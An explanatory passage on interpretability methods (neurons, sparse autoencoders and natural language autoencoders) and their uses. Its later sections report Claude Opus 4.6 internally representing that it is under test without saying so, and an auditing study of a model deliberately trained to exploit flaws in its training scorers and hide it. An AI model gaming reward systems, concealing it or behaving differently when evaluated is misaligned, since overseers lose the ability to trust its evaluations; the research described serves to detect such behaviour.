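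Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), then tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and didn't require training a dictionary first.

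SAEs could be useful even if individual MLP neurons are readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read individual neurons to see what an MLP adds to the stream, but they would still need a method such as an SAE to separate what has accumulated there.

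### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructs an activation vector from a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models at Anthropic. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

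1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and turns them back into a vector.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation vector, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R is the reconstructor. Because the verbalizer produces words, the team uses reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

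The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained both parts on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. This explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80 percent. These figures are for vectors scaled to the same length, so they aren't directly comparable with those for SAEs.

The two parts could have developed a code that people can't read. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

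The descriptions have helped explain strange behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before any obvious clue appeared in the prompt. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. With an SAE, they would have needed a feature linking the user to Russian, with a recognizable label.

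### Sentences compared with a feature list

A fixed list is much more convenient for counting over a dataset. A pirate-speech feature has the same number and the same meaning in all 10,000 replies, so we can count the replies in which it is active. An NLA might describe one reply as pirate dialect, another as nautical slang and a third as an old sailor's voice. A person or a model would then have to decide which descriptions count as pirate speech.

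Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 represents that it is taking a test. They took 50 random tokens from each conversation, and a model judged whether each token's description referred to a test. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of the conversations had at least one such description, and in 7 of those 10 evaluations Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations had such a description, and both were about designing evaluations.

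A conversation counts as positive if just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the totals are sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 percent of conversations would count as positive by chance. The team recommends using the results only to compare conditions. When they deliberately changed the conditions, for example by making the prompts more realistic, the measured rates mostly moved in the expected direction.

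SAEs also take less compute than NLAs. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Describing every token in our 10,000 replies of 200 tokens would mean generating a billion tokens, whereas an SAE needs only one pass through its encoder for each of the 2 million vectors. The team considers NLAs impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a single conversation.

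One can steer a model by editing an NLA's description of its activation. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two resulting vectors and added it to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

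This lets a user steer toward a combination of ideas that has no feature of its own. An SAE user is limited to the features in the dictionary, but can set each one to an exact strength and knows which direction the edit adds. The team ran the experiment to check that the descriptions affect the model's output, and didn't try to outperform other steering methods.

The most serious weakness of NLAs is that their output includes made-up claims. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA's output named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighboring tokens were more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model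 suspects or intends.

The label on an SAE feature can be wrong too, but it stays the same on every text, so we can test it on many examples and correct it once. The feature's activation is also a simple calculation on the vector, while a verbalizer is a language model that may add details that aren't in the vector.

In one auditing test, AI agents had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It added chocolate because it had learned from fictional research that scoring systems prefer this. Agents with an NLA could discover the reason for such habits without access to the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting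 the scoring system.

The researchers trained both tools on ordinary text that didn't include the fictional research. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of that research, whereas the SAE had to learn its features from scratch. The layer also mattered. An NLA just before the middle of the model described the hidden motive, but one two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.
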